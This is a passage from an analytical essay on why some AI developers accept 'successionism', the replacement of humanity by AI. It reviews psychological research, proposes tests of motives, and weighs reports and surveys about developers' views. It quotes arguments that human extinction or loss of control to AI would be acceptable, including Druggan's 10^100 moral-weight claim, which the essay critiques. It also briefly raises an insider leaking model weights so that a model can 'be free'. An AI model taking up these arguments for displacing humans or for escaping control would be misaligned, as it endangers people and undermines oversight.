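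Machines don't carry our genes, so it matters whether the effect extends to children who don't carry them either. *Self‐transcendence as a psychological parenthood motive* comes closest to testing this. According to its abstract, thinking about death strengthened people's desire to have children as a way of going beyond themselves, but not their other reasons for wanting children. It also made some participants, though not all, more willing to adopt, even when the child was 14. But an adopted teenager is still a person, and nobody in these studies had to accept the end of the human line.

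A rival explanation doesn't involve immortality. Animals in dangerous places often breed early, because they may not live long enough to breed later. Griskevicius, Delton and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Contingency in Life History Strategies*, found that signs of danger made people who had grown up relatively poor want children sooner, while those who had grown up relatively wealthy wanted to put their education or career first. If this is right, a reminder of death might make a software engineer who grew up wealthy focus on his work for reasons other than a belief that part of him will survive in the software.

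More seriously, the basic experiment doesn't replicate well. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Cook and colleagues, repeated one of the original studies, published in 1994, with more than 2,000 participants at 21 laboratories. The original researchers advised some of the laboratories but not others. The overall effect was 0.07 on a scale nearly the same as *d*, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. A 2010 review of the field had put the average effect at about 0.8.

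Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that the Many Labs team had departed from its preregistered plan and that this could hide a real effect. But other large tests have also failed to replicate the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two experiments, one with 101 Norwegians and one with 784 Americans, that looked for an effect on patriotism and related attitudes.

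*Registered Replication Report*, with 3,447 participants at 22 laboratories, confirmed part of the theory, that reminding people of death can make them think about it. It is uncertain whether those thoughts then change what people value. Lihan Chen and colleagues examined this in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of 643 to 825 studies, depending on the analysis. According to *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on the statistics blog Replication Index, their review may put an end to the theory.

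None of these replications asked people whether they wanted children, so Wisman and Goldenberg could still be right. But they used the same kind of death reminder, at a time when psychologists often published small studies that later failed to replicate. Their result shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats it on a large scale.

Even if terror management theory were correct, it might predict the opposite of successionism. According to the theory, people who think about death hold more tightly to their own group and its way of life. Humanity is the largest group anyone belongs to, and most sources of symbolic immortality, including the books and research that Scheffler had in mind, depend on its survival. On this account, thinking about death would push someone towards successionism only if they already thought that machines would carry on what matters.

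A builder's colleagues might influence how he responds to thoughts of death. In *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues combined 64 results from experiments that reminded people of death and of a social norm, such as being helpful. Thinking about death made people follow the norm more closely, with an average effect of 0.34. In a company where everybody admires whoever brings superintelligence nearer, thoughts of death might therefore make people work harder on it. But Schindler and colleagues also found signs that researchers had published successful results and left out failures, so the true effect is probably smaller.

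### The need to matter

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, has a theory that fits the builder's cosmic role without invoking death. He thinks everyone wants to matter, to be somebody who deserves respect. People try to regain this significance after a humiliation or a failure, but they also pursue good opportunities to gain more. What they do also depends on a narrative about which actions earn significance and a network of people who believe the narrative and reward those actions.

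Kruglanski developed the theory mostly to explain terrorism. He and his colleagues studied detained Islamist militants in the Philippines and former Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, and found that those who reported more humiliation or shame tended to hold more extreme views. In 2017, Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski analysed the records of almost 1,500 people radicalised in the United States. Those who had failed at work or had trouble in their relationships were more likely than the others to have used violence.

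Kruglanski thinks the same need that leads some people to terrorism leads others to become aid workers or doctors, so the comparison with terrorists is less insulting than it sounds. His theory is useful here because it separates the need from the narrative about how to satisfy it. Two engineers may want equally badly to matter. If one has colleagues who think people will remember whoever cures malaria, and the other has colleagues who think people will remember whoever builds humanity's successor, the two may form very different ideas about what is worth sacrificing.

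The theory could explain why the cosmic role attracts builders and why some of them will give up a lot for it. Kruglanski argues that when the need for significance becomes strong enough, people stop caring about goals that normally restrain them, such as safety and family. If so, a builder could accept the loss of humanity without thinking of it as a legacy, because he would give the loss less thought. De Garis somewhat resembles such a builder, although he thought about the loss a great deal.

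Most of the evidence is correlational, and a man who has joined an armed group may remember humiliations he would otherwise have forgotten, or may have suffered them because he joined. Unlike members of these groups, many AI developers already have money, status and interesting work. They would have to be responding to a chance to gain significance rather than to a loss of it, and Kruglanski's best-known field studies are mostly about loss.

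### Coming to like what seems certain

People also seem to adjust their preferences to what they expect. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2000, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave nearly 300 people differing accounts of who was likely to win, then asked them how desirable a George W. Bush or Al Gore presidency would be. The more likely a Bush victory seemed, the better it looked to both Republicans and Democrats, and the same was true of Gore. The researchers compared this anticipatory rationalization to sour grapes and sweet lemons, because people ran down what they probably couldn't have and talked up what they were probably going to get.

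People who supported neither party didn't show the effect. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise an outcome only if they care enough to be upset by the wrong result. Builders have thought about superintelligence for years, so they may be more prone to rationalising its outcome than people who hardly think about it.

In 2018, Kristin Laurin tested the idea outside the laboratory in three field studies. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before, although they had known it was coming. Americans who disliked Donald Trump became a little warmer towards his presidency right after his inauguration, and a smoking ban in Ontario had a similar effect on smokers. People therefore seem to do some of their rationalising only once a change happens, even when they expected it.

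If people grow fonder of a change once it is real, builders are probably less fond of replacement now than they would be after a handover. This is worrying if AI systems take over one job or decision at a time. Each step will be real before anyone has settled whether the whole process is a good idea, and people may grow fonder of the process with every step.

People who think the loss of humanity is inevitable, as Sutton more or less does, could come to accept it through anticipatory rationalization, even if they saw no heroic role for themselves. If this explains most of the acceptance among builders, the hypothesis about significance isn't needed.

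The end of the species, however, is far worse than a disappointing president, and Kay's Democrats could expect another election in four years. Our own deaths are a better comparison because they are certain and very bad. One of Kulveit's readers described three ways people cope with mortality: they accept it as unavoidable, avoid thinking about it, or decide that death gives life meaning. Only the last resembles successionism, and the reader expected acceptance to be the most common response to AI as well. The man at an AI lab who saw no alternative to disempowerment had accepted it in this way.

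### Good causes and bad conduct

In the last step of the hypothesis, accepting replacement changes what builders do. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, spent decades studying how ordinary people manage to violate their own moral standards. He called the process moral disengagement and listed eight methods. A person can use a mild word for what he does, compare it with something worse, blame his orders, share the responsibility with many others, ignore the consequences, see the victims as less than human, or say they brought it on themselves. The most powerful method, in Bandura's view, is moral justification, which means telling oneself that the act serves a higher purpose. Someone who does this has no guilt to suppress and may be proud of the act.

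Successionism would be a moral justification on an enormous scale. It would let a builder replace a thought that is hard to live with, "I am gambling with everyone's life to make money," with a much easier one, "I am helping the universe wake up."

In 2005, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a study of staff at prisons in three southern American states. Some carried out executions, others supported the families and the condemned prisoners, and the rest were guards who played no part. The executioners showed the most moral disengagement, and those who supported the families showed the least. This is about as close as the research comes to studying people whose jobs could lead to deaths. But men who already had few doubts about the death penalty may have been more willing to join the execution teams, so the work may not have caused their disengagement.

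The link between moral disengagement and behaviour is moderate. In 2014, Gianluca Gini and colleagues combined 27 samples, totalling almost 18,000 children and teenagers, and found a correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression. This means that differences in moral disengagement account for about 8% of the differences in aggression. Unlike a playground bully, who can see his victim, a builder might harm everybody at some unknown time in the future, so he may have little guilt to disengage from.

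Bandura's theory could therefore support the claim that a builder who sees replacement as noble will take risks he would otherwise refuse. But it gives no reason to think he would choose this justification over a more modest one. "If we don't build it, a worse company will" excuses the same work and is easier to say to his family.

### Four predictions

The processes overlap so much that a clever person could use one or another of them to explain almost anything a builder said. To be worth believing, the hypothesis has to rule some things out. If the need for significance makes builders accept the loss of humanity, we should expect four things:

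1. Acceptance is more common among people who are more involved in building AI.
2. It grows after people commit themselves to the work.
3. It doesn't change much when they learn that the successor may be worth less than they thought.
4. It falls when somebody else gets the credit for the successor.

Involvement is the easiest to check, since one could ask the same questions of people who train the most powerful models, people who sell software based on them, and people in unrelated jobs. But a difference in their answers would prove little, because people who like the idea of succession may be more eager to build AI. Builders also know more about AI, so if succession were good, they might be the first to see it.

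Testing whether acceptance follows commitment would take longer. Suppose a company hires some applicants and narrowly rejects others who are just as good, and 20% of each group accept succession when they apply. Two years later the figure is 35% among those it hired and 25% among those it rejected. Opinion has moved in both groups, perhaps because of the news, so the effect of the job is the difference between the changes:

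(35 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 10 percentage points

That would be good evidence that the job changed people's views, but not that significance was the reason. The people hired might have learned something or picked up their colleagues' opinions. If the hired group's views changed no more than the rejected group's, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

A better way to separate motive from argument is to test how builders respond to evidence. If a builder accepts succession because he expects the successor to have a wonderful inner life, new research showing that machines like his are much less likely to be conscious should make him a good deal less keen. If he immediately finds another reason, such as that the human spirit will live on in the machine's training data, he was probably not relying on the first one. But people are stubborn about many beliefs, so it would help to give other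 builders equally strong evidence that machines could be conscious. Builders who are stubborn about everything would ignore the evidence in either direction. If the favorable evidence raises acceptance by 20 points and the unfavorable evidence lowers it by 2, builders are weighing the evidence according to what they want.

The last prediction is the most distinctive. To test it, one could describe the same future to two groups of builders, with the same fate for humanity and an equally conscious and kind superintelligence. One group would hear that their own team built it, and the other that a rival did or that AI systems designed it without human help. Someone who cares only about how good the successor is should give the same answer either way. If acceptance is much lower in the second group, builders want to be the ones who bring the successor about.

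Even this result would have two explanations. A builder whose rival ends humanity loses his glory, but he also has nothing to feel guilty about, so he has less need to tell himself that the outcome is fine. A third version could separate the two explanations: his early research made the successor possible and everyone remembers him for it, but a rival took the final dangerous step against his advice. If he still finds the outcome acceptable, glory probably matters more to him, and if he doesn't, dissonance is the better explanation.

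All these tests rely on honest answers, and a builder may not want to tell a researcher that he wouldn't mind the end of humanity. Some successionists say so in public, but they may not be typical of people who share this view.

### The same story about the other side

The main objection, mentioned at the start, is that someone could write much the same analysis of the AI safety movement. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, raised it in a comment. He agreed that the way ideas spread is powerful and underrated, but described Kulveit's analysis as a new weapon the safety movement had developed against its enemy. He would have preferred three posts, first a neutral one about how ideas spread that both sides could accept, then one arguing against successionism, and only then one about why people believe it.

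A need for significance can also help explain why people believe that AI may kill everyone. The belief gives them a heroic role, trying to save the world while others ignore the danger. A commenter mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that part of the appeal is the feeling of knowing an enormously important secret. A person who has left a well-paid job to work on safety also has a strong reason not to discover that the danger was imaginary. Even despair can be comforting. The reader who selected Kulveit's post for wider attention on LessWrong wondered whether he found it a relief to think that doom was very likely, because further bad news would hurt less and the fate of the cosmos wouldn't depend on whether he was good enough.

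Believing that AI is dangerous frightens people and gives a builder a reason to stop, while successionism gives him a reason to carry on. His belief in successionism is therefore more suspect, because it justifies what he is already doing. But fear of AI can also justify building it, as it has for founders who believed that they alone could make it safe.

Kulveit conceded in his reply that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom. He had notes on them, but considered the subject less neglected because others had already written good posts about it. He had found that readers didn't see the point of an abstract explanation without an example. He thought any example would have been controversial, because explaining how any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. He accepted that he could have used several examples instead of one.

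If explaining how any ideology spreads weakens it, as Kulveit admits, then such explanations weaken true beliefs as well as false ones. Someone who becomes less confident in succession after reading Kulveit hasn't necessarily learned anything about succession.

Another commenter thought that most people reach their views on the subject largely by reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-term future. Kulveit doubted this, saying that these questions are so hard that one can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so people without much philosophical discipline will end up with whatever suits their existing beliefs. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind. The philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacement in a careful paper, but his gentle, voluntary version is very different from what Kulveit was attacking. Kulveit's argument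 also applies to him, since opponents of succession have to answer the same hard questions.

Motives don't refute arguments, but they matter when we are asked to take somebody's word for something. Suppose that a builder would have a 30% chance of favouring succession if it were really a good idea, and a 10% chance if it weren't. His opinion is then worth something:

0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3

If a builder is three times as likely to favour succession when it is a good idea as when it isn't, hearing that he favours it should triple the odds we give to its being a good idea. If his need for significance makes him 30% likely to favour it whether or not it is a good idea, his opinion should leave the odds unchanged. The same is true of a safety researcher who says that AI will probably kill us, if he would have said so whatever the evidence was.

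## What is known about AI developers' beliefs and conduct

No representative survey of AI developers seems to have asked whether they would accept replacement by machines, so most of the evidence is what journalists and insiders have heard at parties, conferences and private meetings. It is enough to show that some people at the leading companies are successionists, but it is much weaker evidence of how many there are or whether a need for significance led them to that view.

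### What people say in private

The guests at Dan Faggella's New York symposium in September 2025 knew that their view was taboo. Sigal Samuel, who reported on it for Vox, had to agree to name only the keynote speakers before she could attend. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help to shape American AI policy. They applauded Faggella's talk loudly. Over drinks afterwards, the AI company researcher who thought the human spirit would live on through training text cheerfully told the group that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with it".

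Samuel writes that successionism "is not a fringe view". The New York symposium is poor evidence for this, because it was invitation-only and its subject attracted people who already liked the idea. Faggella had held an earlier one in San Francisco in June 2025. According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he told the reporter in advance that it was "very much focused on posthuman transition" and not on AI that remains a tool. Even if some guests worked for AI companies, their attendance wouldn't show how many AI developers are successionists. Some of the guests in New York were transhumanists who hoped to keep some version of humanity going.

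Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, has given seemingly conflicting accounts of how many people in AI believe it would be good to wipe out people. Tech Policy Press quotes him telling Vox that he meets many who do. But he told David Price, who wrote an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on these "Cheerful Apocalyptics", that few people believe this, though they hold positions of great influence. In extracts from the essay published in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Lanier also calls such sentiments a staple of conversation wherever AI researchers get together.

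Both accounts could be true. Suppose that 3% of AI researchers are successionists, and that Lanier has dinner with twelve researchers picked at random. The chance that at least one of them is a successionist is:

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31

If 97% of AI researchers rejected successionism, someone who had dinner with twelve randomly chosen researchers every week would still meet successionists at about sixteen dinners a year. They would probably also remember those dinners better than the ones with more ordinary conversation.

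The journalist Jasmine Sun has probably come closest to a fair sample. She interviewed researchers at the leading labs, some of them friends and some strangers, about AI for an hour each, off the record. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she didn't think a preference for AI rule was common in the labs. But she had met it among prominent people in the wider AI world. One worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge after AGI. Another said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. The first is a control successionist. The second may not care much about people, which is a different attitude.

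### What people say in public

Price calls the view "a niche position in the AI world" that has influential believers. His main example is Richard Sutton, who asked him whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price then asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought "it would be OK" if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

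Sutton's answer to Price goes further than his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, because Price asked about killing rather than loss of control. But his answer depends on a major condition, and he didn't say that humans are in fact holding the universe back. Landymore points out in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models.

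Émile Torres makes a much broader claim in an interview with Jacobin (2025), that many of Silicon Valley's leaders hold a worldview in which digital beings replace us. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group several such beliefs under the label "TESCREAL". Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative about the people building AI. We can't use it to count successionists, because the "T" stands for transhumanism, which includes people who want to live to 200 but would hate to be replaced. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Peter Thiel struggled to say whether he would prefer the human race to endure, but his hesitation doesn't show that he is a successionist, and he isn't an AI developer.

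Michael Druggan is a clearer case, because he worked at xAI and argued for the view under his own name. When another user on X said they would prefer their own child to live, he replied, "Selfish tbh." He left the company in 2025 and wrote on X that it was because of posts "relating to my stance on AI philosophy", according to Tech Issues Today. The evidence about his departure is thin, since it comes mainly from his own post as quoted by a minor technology site, and xAI does not seem to have issued a statement. PUPUWEB, a weaker source still, says that Elon Musk responded to the news with "Philosophical disagreements."

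Druggan denied being anti-human and said he didn't want extinction. His argument was that if a future AI had 10¹⁰⁰ times the moral significance of a human, it would be extremely selfish of him to do anything to prevent it from existing, even if it threatened the people he cared about most. Taken literally, that number justifies almost anything. If one such AI is worth 10¹⁰⁰ people, a plan that kills all eight billion of us is worthwhile as long as its chance of producing the AI is greater than:

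8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁰⁰ = 8 × 10⁻⁹¹

This is far smaller than the chance of picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe. Even the most hopeless plan would pass the test, so the argument depends entirely on where the number came from, and Druggan seems to have made it up as an illustration.

### What the surveys asked

After Druggan left, people on Reddit said that 10% of AI researchers think human extinction might be acceptable if AI is superior. Tech Issues Today repeats the figure but calls it "supposed" and names no survey behind it. Andrew Critch's percentages are his own estimates of what will happen and don't measure how many developers would welcome it.

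Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked about risk. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* describes one in which 355 machine learning researchers divided probability between good and bad outcomes for humanity. A successionist could say that human-level AI will probably be terrible for humanity and still want to build it, so his answers could match those of someone who dreads it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has a similar limitation. It found that 77% of AI experts agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that people overstate such risks. Faggella would presumably agree with the first statement, since he fears a bad successor.

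A survey that did ask about replacement would have to overcome two problems. The first is that many people don't reply. Nearly four times as many researchers ignored the AI Impacts survey as answered it, and successionists who think their view is taboo might be even less willing to answer. Suppose 5% of developers are successionists, and 10% of them reply, compared with 20% of everybody else. The share of successionists among the replies would be:

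(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.026

So the survey would report about half the true figure. An anonymous survey that didn't announce its subject in advance would do better.

The other problem is that survey questions can be vague. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in a survey about extinction and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. A question about replacement would be useless for the same reason unless it specified what happens to people. Researchers could ask, for example, "Over two centuries, people choose to have fewer children until none are left, and conscious AIs carry on. Would this be good, acceptable or bad?" In other versions, the machines could kill everyone or leave them alive but powerless.

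Psychologists have asked the public about extinction, though not about AI successors. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether it would be a good outcome, a bad one or neither if humans went extinct in the next 100 years:

- United States, 185 people: 68.6% bad, 6.5% good, 24.9% neither
- China, 143 people: 69.9% bad, 9.1% good, 21.0% neither
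- United States, a second study of 251 people: 66.1% bad, 6.8% good, 27.1% neither

The respondents came from online panels, and only about 42 of them said that human extinction would be good. Some may have had environmental reasons. Still, the figures are a reason for caution in interpreting shocking remarks heard at AI parties. If about 7% of ordinary Americans say that human extinction would be good, then finding the same percentage at an AI company wouldn't show that building AI had changed people's values.

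Most participants imagined a catastrophe in which everyone died in great suffering. They thought a painless extinction would be less bad, though still bad on average. One of their strongest reasons was that all human progress would be lost. A successionist would answer that the machines would preserve that progress.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied how much people think human extinction is bad because of the deaths and how much because of the lost future. They asked British participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. Most people therefore seemed to object mainly to the killing. The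 share rose to 47% when the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them, and was 77% when participants read that survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long and wonderful future. The corresponding figures in an American sample were 19%, 29% and 67%, although the rise from 19% to 29% could have been chance.

This suggests that people would still care about the end of humanity if it were gentle. When there are fewer deaths to think about, at least as many people seem to notice that humanity is ending. But the description of the wonderful future also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. Schubert and colleagues didn't test what people would say if machines preserved that knowledge and enjoyed the wonderful future themselves. We therefore can't tell whether participants wanted a good future for humans in particular or a good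 future for anyone, which is what successionists and their opponents disagree about.

### Heaven, prestige and funding

Long before the symposium, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, was asking what roboticists gain from these visions. His 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" compared popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found the belief that the present world is corrupt and the body is weak, but that a new world is coming in which the faithful will have better bodies. Moravec imagined these bodies as machines. For a 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci spent time with roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, and with users of the virtual world Second Life. He argued that promises of salvation by machine bring roboticists prestige and help them attract funding.

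The resemblance to religion doesn't by itself explain why some people want AI to replace humanity and others want to prevent it, because both groups' views have it. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites Geraci and finds a six-stage apocalyptic plot, from a fallen world to a final utopia, in the story told by people who fear AI. Its hero is the researcher who works out how to align the machines. Thelot also concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow, because an ancient fear can be about a real danger, as the fear of floods is.

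Geraci's claim about prestige and funding is more useful because it yields a prediction. If cosmic visions attract money, people should talk about them openly when funders are listening. Hugo de Garis did, and he eventually got his Chinese grant, though the officials may have wanted the artificial brain and ignored his talk of godlike machines. But the people at Faggella's symposium wanted anonymity, and Druggan apparently lost his job because of his openness. Today's companies promise to cure diseases and automate office work, and they raise far more money than Moravec ever did. A wish for funding therefore doesn't explain what a researcher tells a journalist anonymously over drinks.

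Prestige among colleagues might explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI. Sun says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and that people admire whoever builds something disruptive. This is close to Arie Kruglanski's idea that a person's network decides what earns significance. But these colleagues reward building, and someone can earn their admiration by automating accountancy without believing that AI should succeed humanity.

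### How the four predictions do

None of the four predictions about significance has had a proper test, and the known cases point in different directions.

If a sense of significance leads people to accept succession, acceptance should be more common among those closer to the work. Sutton, Druggan and the researcher at the drinks all fit this pattern. But Faggella researches markets, Derek Shiller is a philosopher, and one of the keenest guests at the symposium was a biologist, so they can't be hoping to be credited as engineers with building humanity's heir. Faggella may get his significance from leading a movement. But if spreading an idea counts as well as building a machine, the hypothesis covers anyone who argues for succession in public, and no example could count against it.

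Some people who work closely on AI also want its development to go more slowly. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for the means to pace it. That is far more people than anyone has counted on the successionist side, although people who sign a petition aren't a random sample. The petition does show that many builders aren't so attached to a role in cosmic history that they want to rush towards it. It doesn't show that they reject succession, since Faggella also wants governments to slow the race down.

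The second prediction is that acceptance of successionism grows after people commit themselves to building AI. De Garis, Moravec and Sutton all seem to fit, since each appears to have started the work before accepting the idea. But people tend to choose a career in their twenties and write about its meaning when they are older, so this order is common anyway. Nobody recorded what these men thought about humanity's future before they started.

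It is also hard to say whether successionists would change their minds if the successor turned out to be worth less than they thought. The researcher at the drinks gave as a reason that the machines were trained on human text, which would still be true if they could feel nothing. Sutton and Druggan both make their views conditional, either on humans holding the universe back or on the AI having enormous moral significance. We would expect such conditions from people who care about the successor's value, but nobody knows whether they would give up the conclusion if the conditions failed.

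Druggan's departure comes closest to testing the last prediction, that acceptance falls when somebody else gets the credit. After he lost his place at a company trying to build superintelligence, he kept arguing that creating it was worth the risk. That is slight evidence against the prediction, though he may have expected to find similar work elsewhere. Sutton gives away his research, which a man who wanted all the glory probably wouldn't do, but he already has a Turing Award. OpenAI's lawyer accused Musk in court of worrying more about AI whenever someone else was in charge. If true, that might seem to fit the prediction best, but it concerns his fear of AI, not whether he thinks humanity should give way to it.

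### Other reasons to build, and other reasons to accept

A person's reasons for building AI often do not explain why that person accepts the end of humanity, and vice versa.

Money and competition are good explanations of why people build AI. Sun lists several motives she has heard from researchers, including optimism about what AI will do for people, a belief that the technology is coming anyway, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" if they don't secure their own future. These motives also explain why people who admit that AI may be dangerous keep working on it, but someone could have all of them and still be horrified by succession. Money doesn't explain why anyone would be cheerful about extinction. Tobacco executives are also well paid, and they don't usually describe the deaths their product causes as progress.

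Curiosity explains a little more. In 2015 the New Yorker reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work made modern neural networks possible, expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he continued his research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton is not a successionist, and he has since become one of the best-known people warning about AI. But the man who cared more about AIs a thousand years from now than about humans next year sounds like somebody who wants to know what happens even if he has no part in it, and whose curiosity has crowded out his other concerns.

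Some people may have been convinced by an argument. A student who decides that only experiences matter, no matter who has them, already accepts much of the case for experiential successionism before meeting anyone who builds AI. Sun thinks that some of the people she met became indifferent for intellectual reasons, such as a belief that the more intelligent species deserves more. Shiller's paper reads as if he reached a strange conclusion by following an argument. If this explanation is right, successionists should hold similar views about other subjects, such as animals and future generations, and should have held them before they joined a lab. Researchers could test both predictions with a few dozen careful interviews.

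Landymore observes that successionists treat humans as expendable but also give us an important part in the history of the universe, as the stepping stone to something greater. This counts in favour of significance as an explanation of successionism's appeal. Landymore considers the combination a critical flaw, but it isn't a contradiction, since a booster rocket is both essential and disposable. The argument doesn't require humans to have an important part, though. If artificial lives would be better than ours, that is a reason to create them whether or not humanity has a cosmic purpose, and Shiller makes his case without one. Moravec, de Garis, Sutton and Faggella all include it anyway, so they probably get something from the grander story besides the argument. They might still accept the conclusion without it.

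The best guess is that people accept succession for different reasons, and that a wish to matter is important to some of them. De Garis said this was true of him. For the lab employees whom Samuel, Lanier and Sun describe, the only evidence is a sentence or two that someone else wrote down or remembered.

### Has it changed any decision?

De Garis is still the clearest example of a builder acting on the belief, though the only evidence of his motives is his own account, and he never came close to building an artilect.

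Other documented effects of successionist beliefs are mostly on the believers' own lives or on their opponents. Druggan apparently lost his job at xAI. Musk disagreed with Larry Page's remark and says that it led him to help found OpenAI. Lanier says that some AI workers don't want a "bio baby" because they fear that it would attach them to the biological world. That would be a striking sacrifice for a belief, but the account is second-hand, and these workers may not have wanted children anyway.

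Samuel argues that successionists are gaining political power, citing their money and connections. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Guillaume Verdon's company. The company is trying to build extremely efficient computers, so someone could invest in it without sharing Verdon's views about the universe. Think tank staff also attended the symposium, but Samuel doesn't name any policy that changed as a result.

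Sun thinks the belief makes it harder to agree on safety policy, because people who can't agree that humans should stay in control won't agree on how to ensure it. She also thinks attitudes inside the industry matter more than you would expect from the number of people who hold them, since very few people can build the most advanced systems. If caution is embarrassing, she argues, some of the best young researchers will choose to make AI more powerful instead of safer. Both effects are plausible, but they are her inferences. The second comes mostly from contempt for "doomers", and many who share that contempt believe faster technology will be wonderful for humans.

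There is no public evidence that a company trained a model sooner, released one earlier or dropped a safeguard because somebody there wanted machines to replace humans. If anyone senior at OpenAI has such a wish, it didn't prevent the company's pauses in 2026. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, the new policy referred to the company's lead over competitors, which is an ordinary commercial worry.

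This evidence mainly concerns decisions that companies make openly and that many people have to approve. A belief shared by 3% of employees is unlikely to change those decisions. But one person with the right access could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and release it because he thinks it deserves to be free. Nobody is known to have done this.
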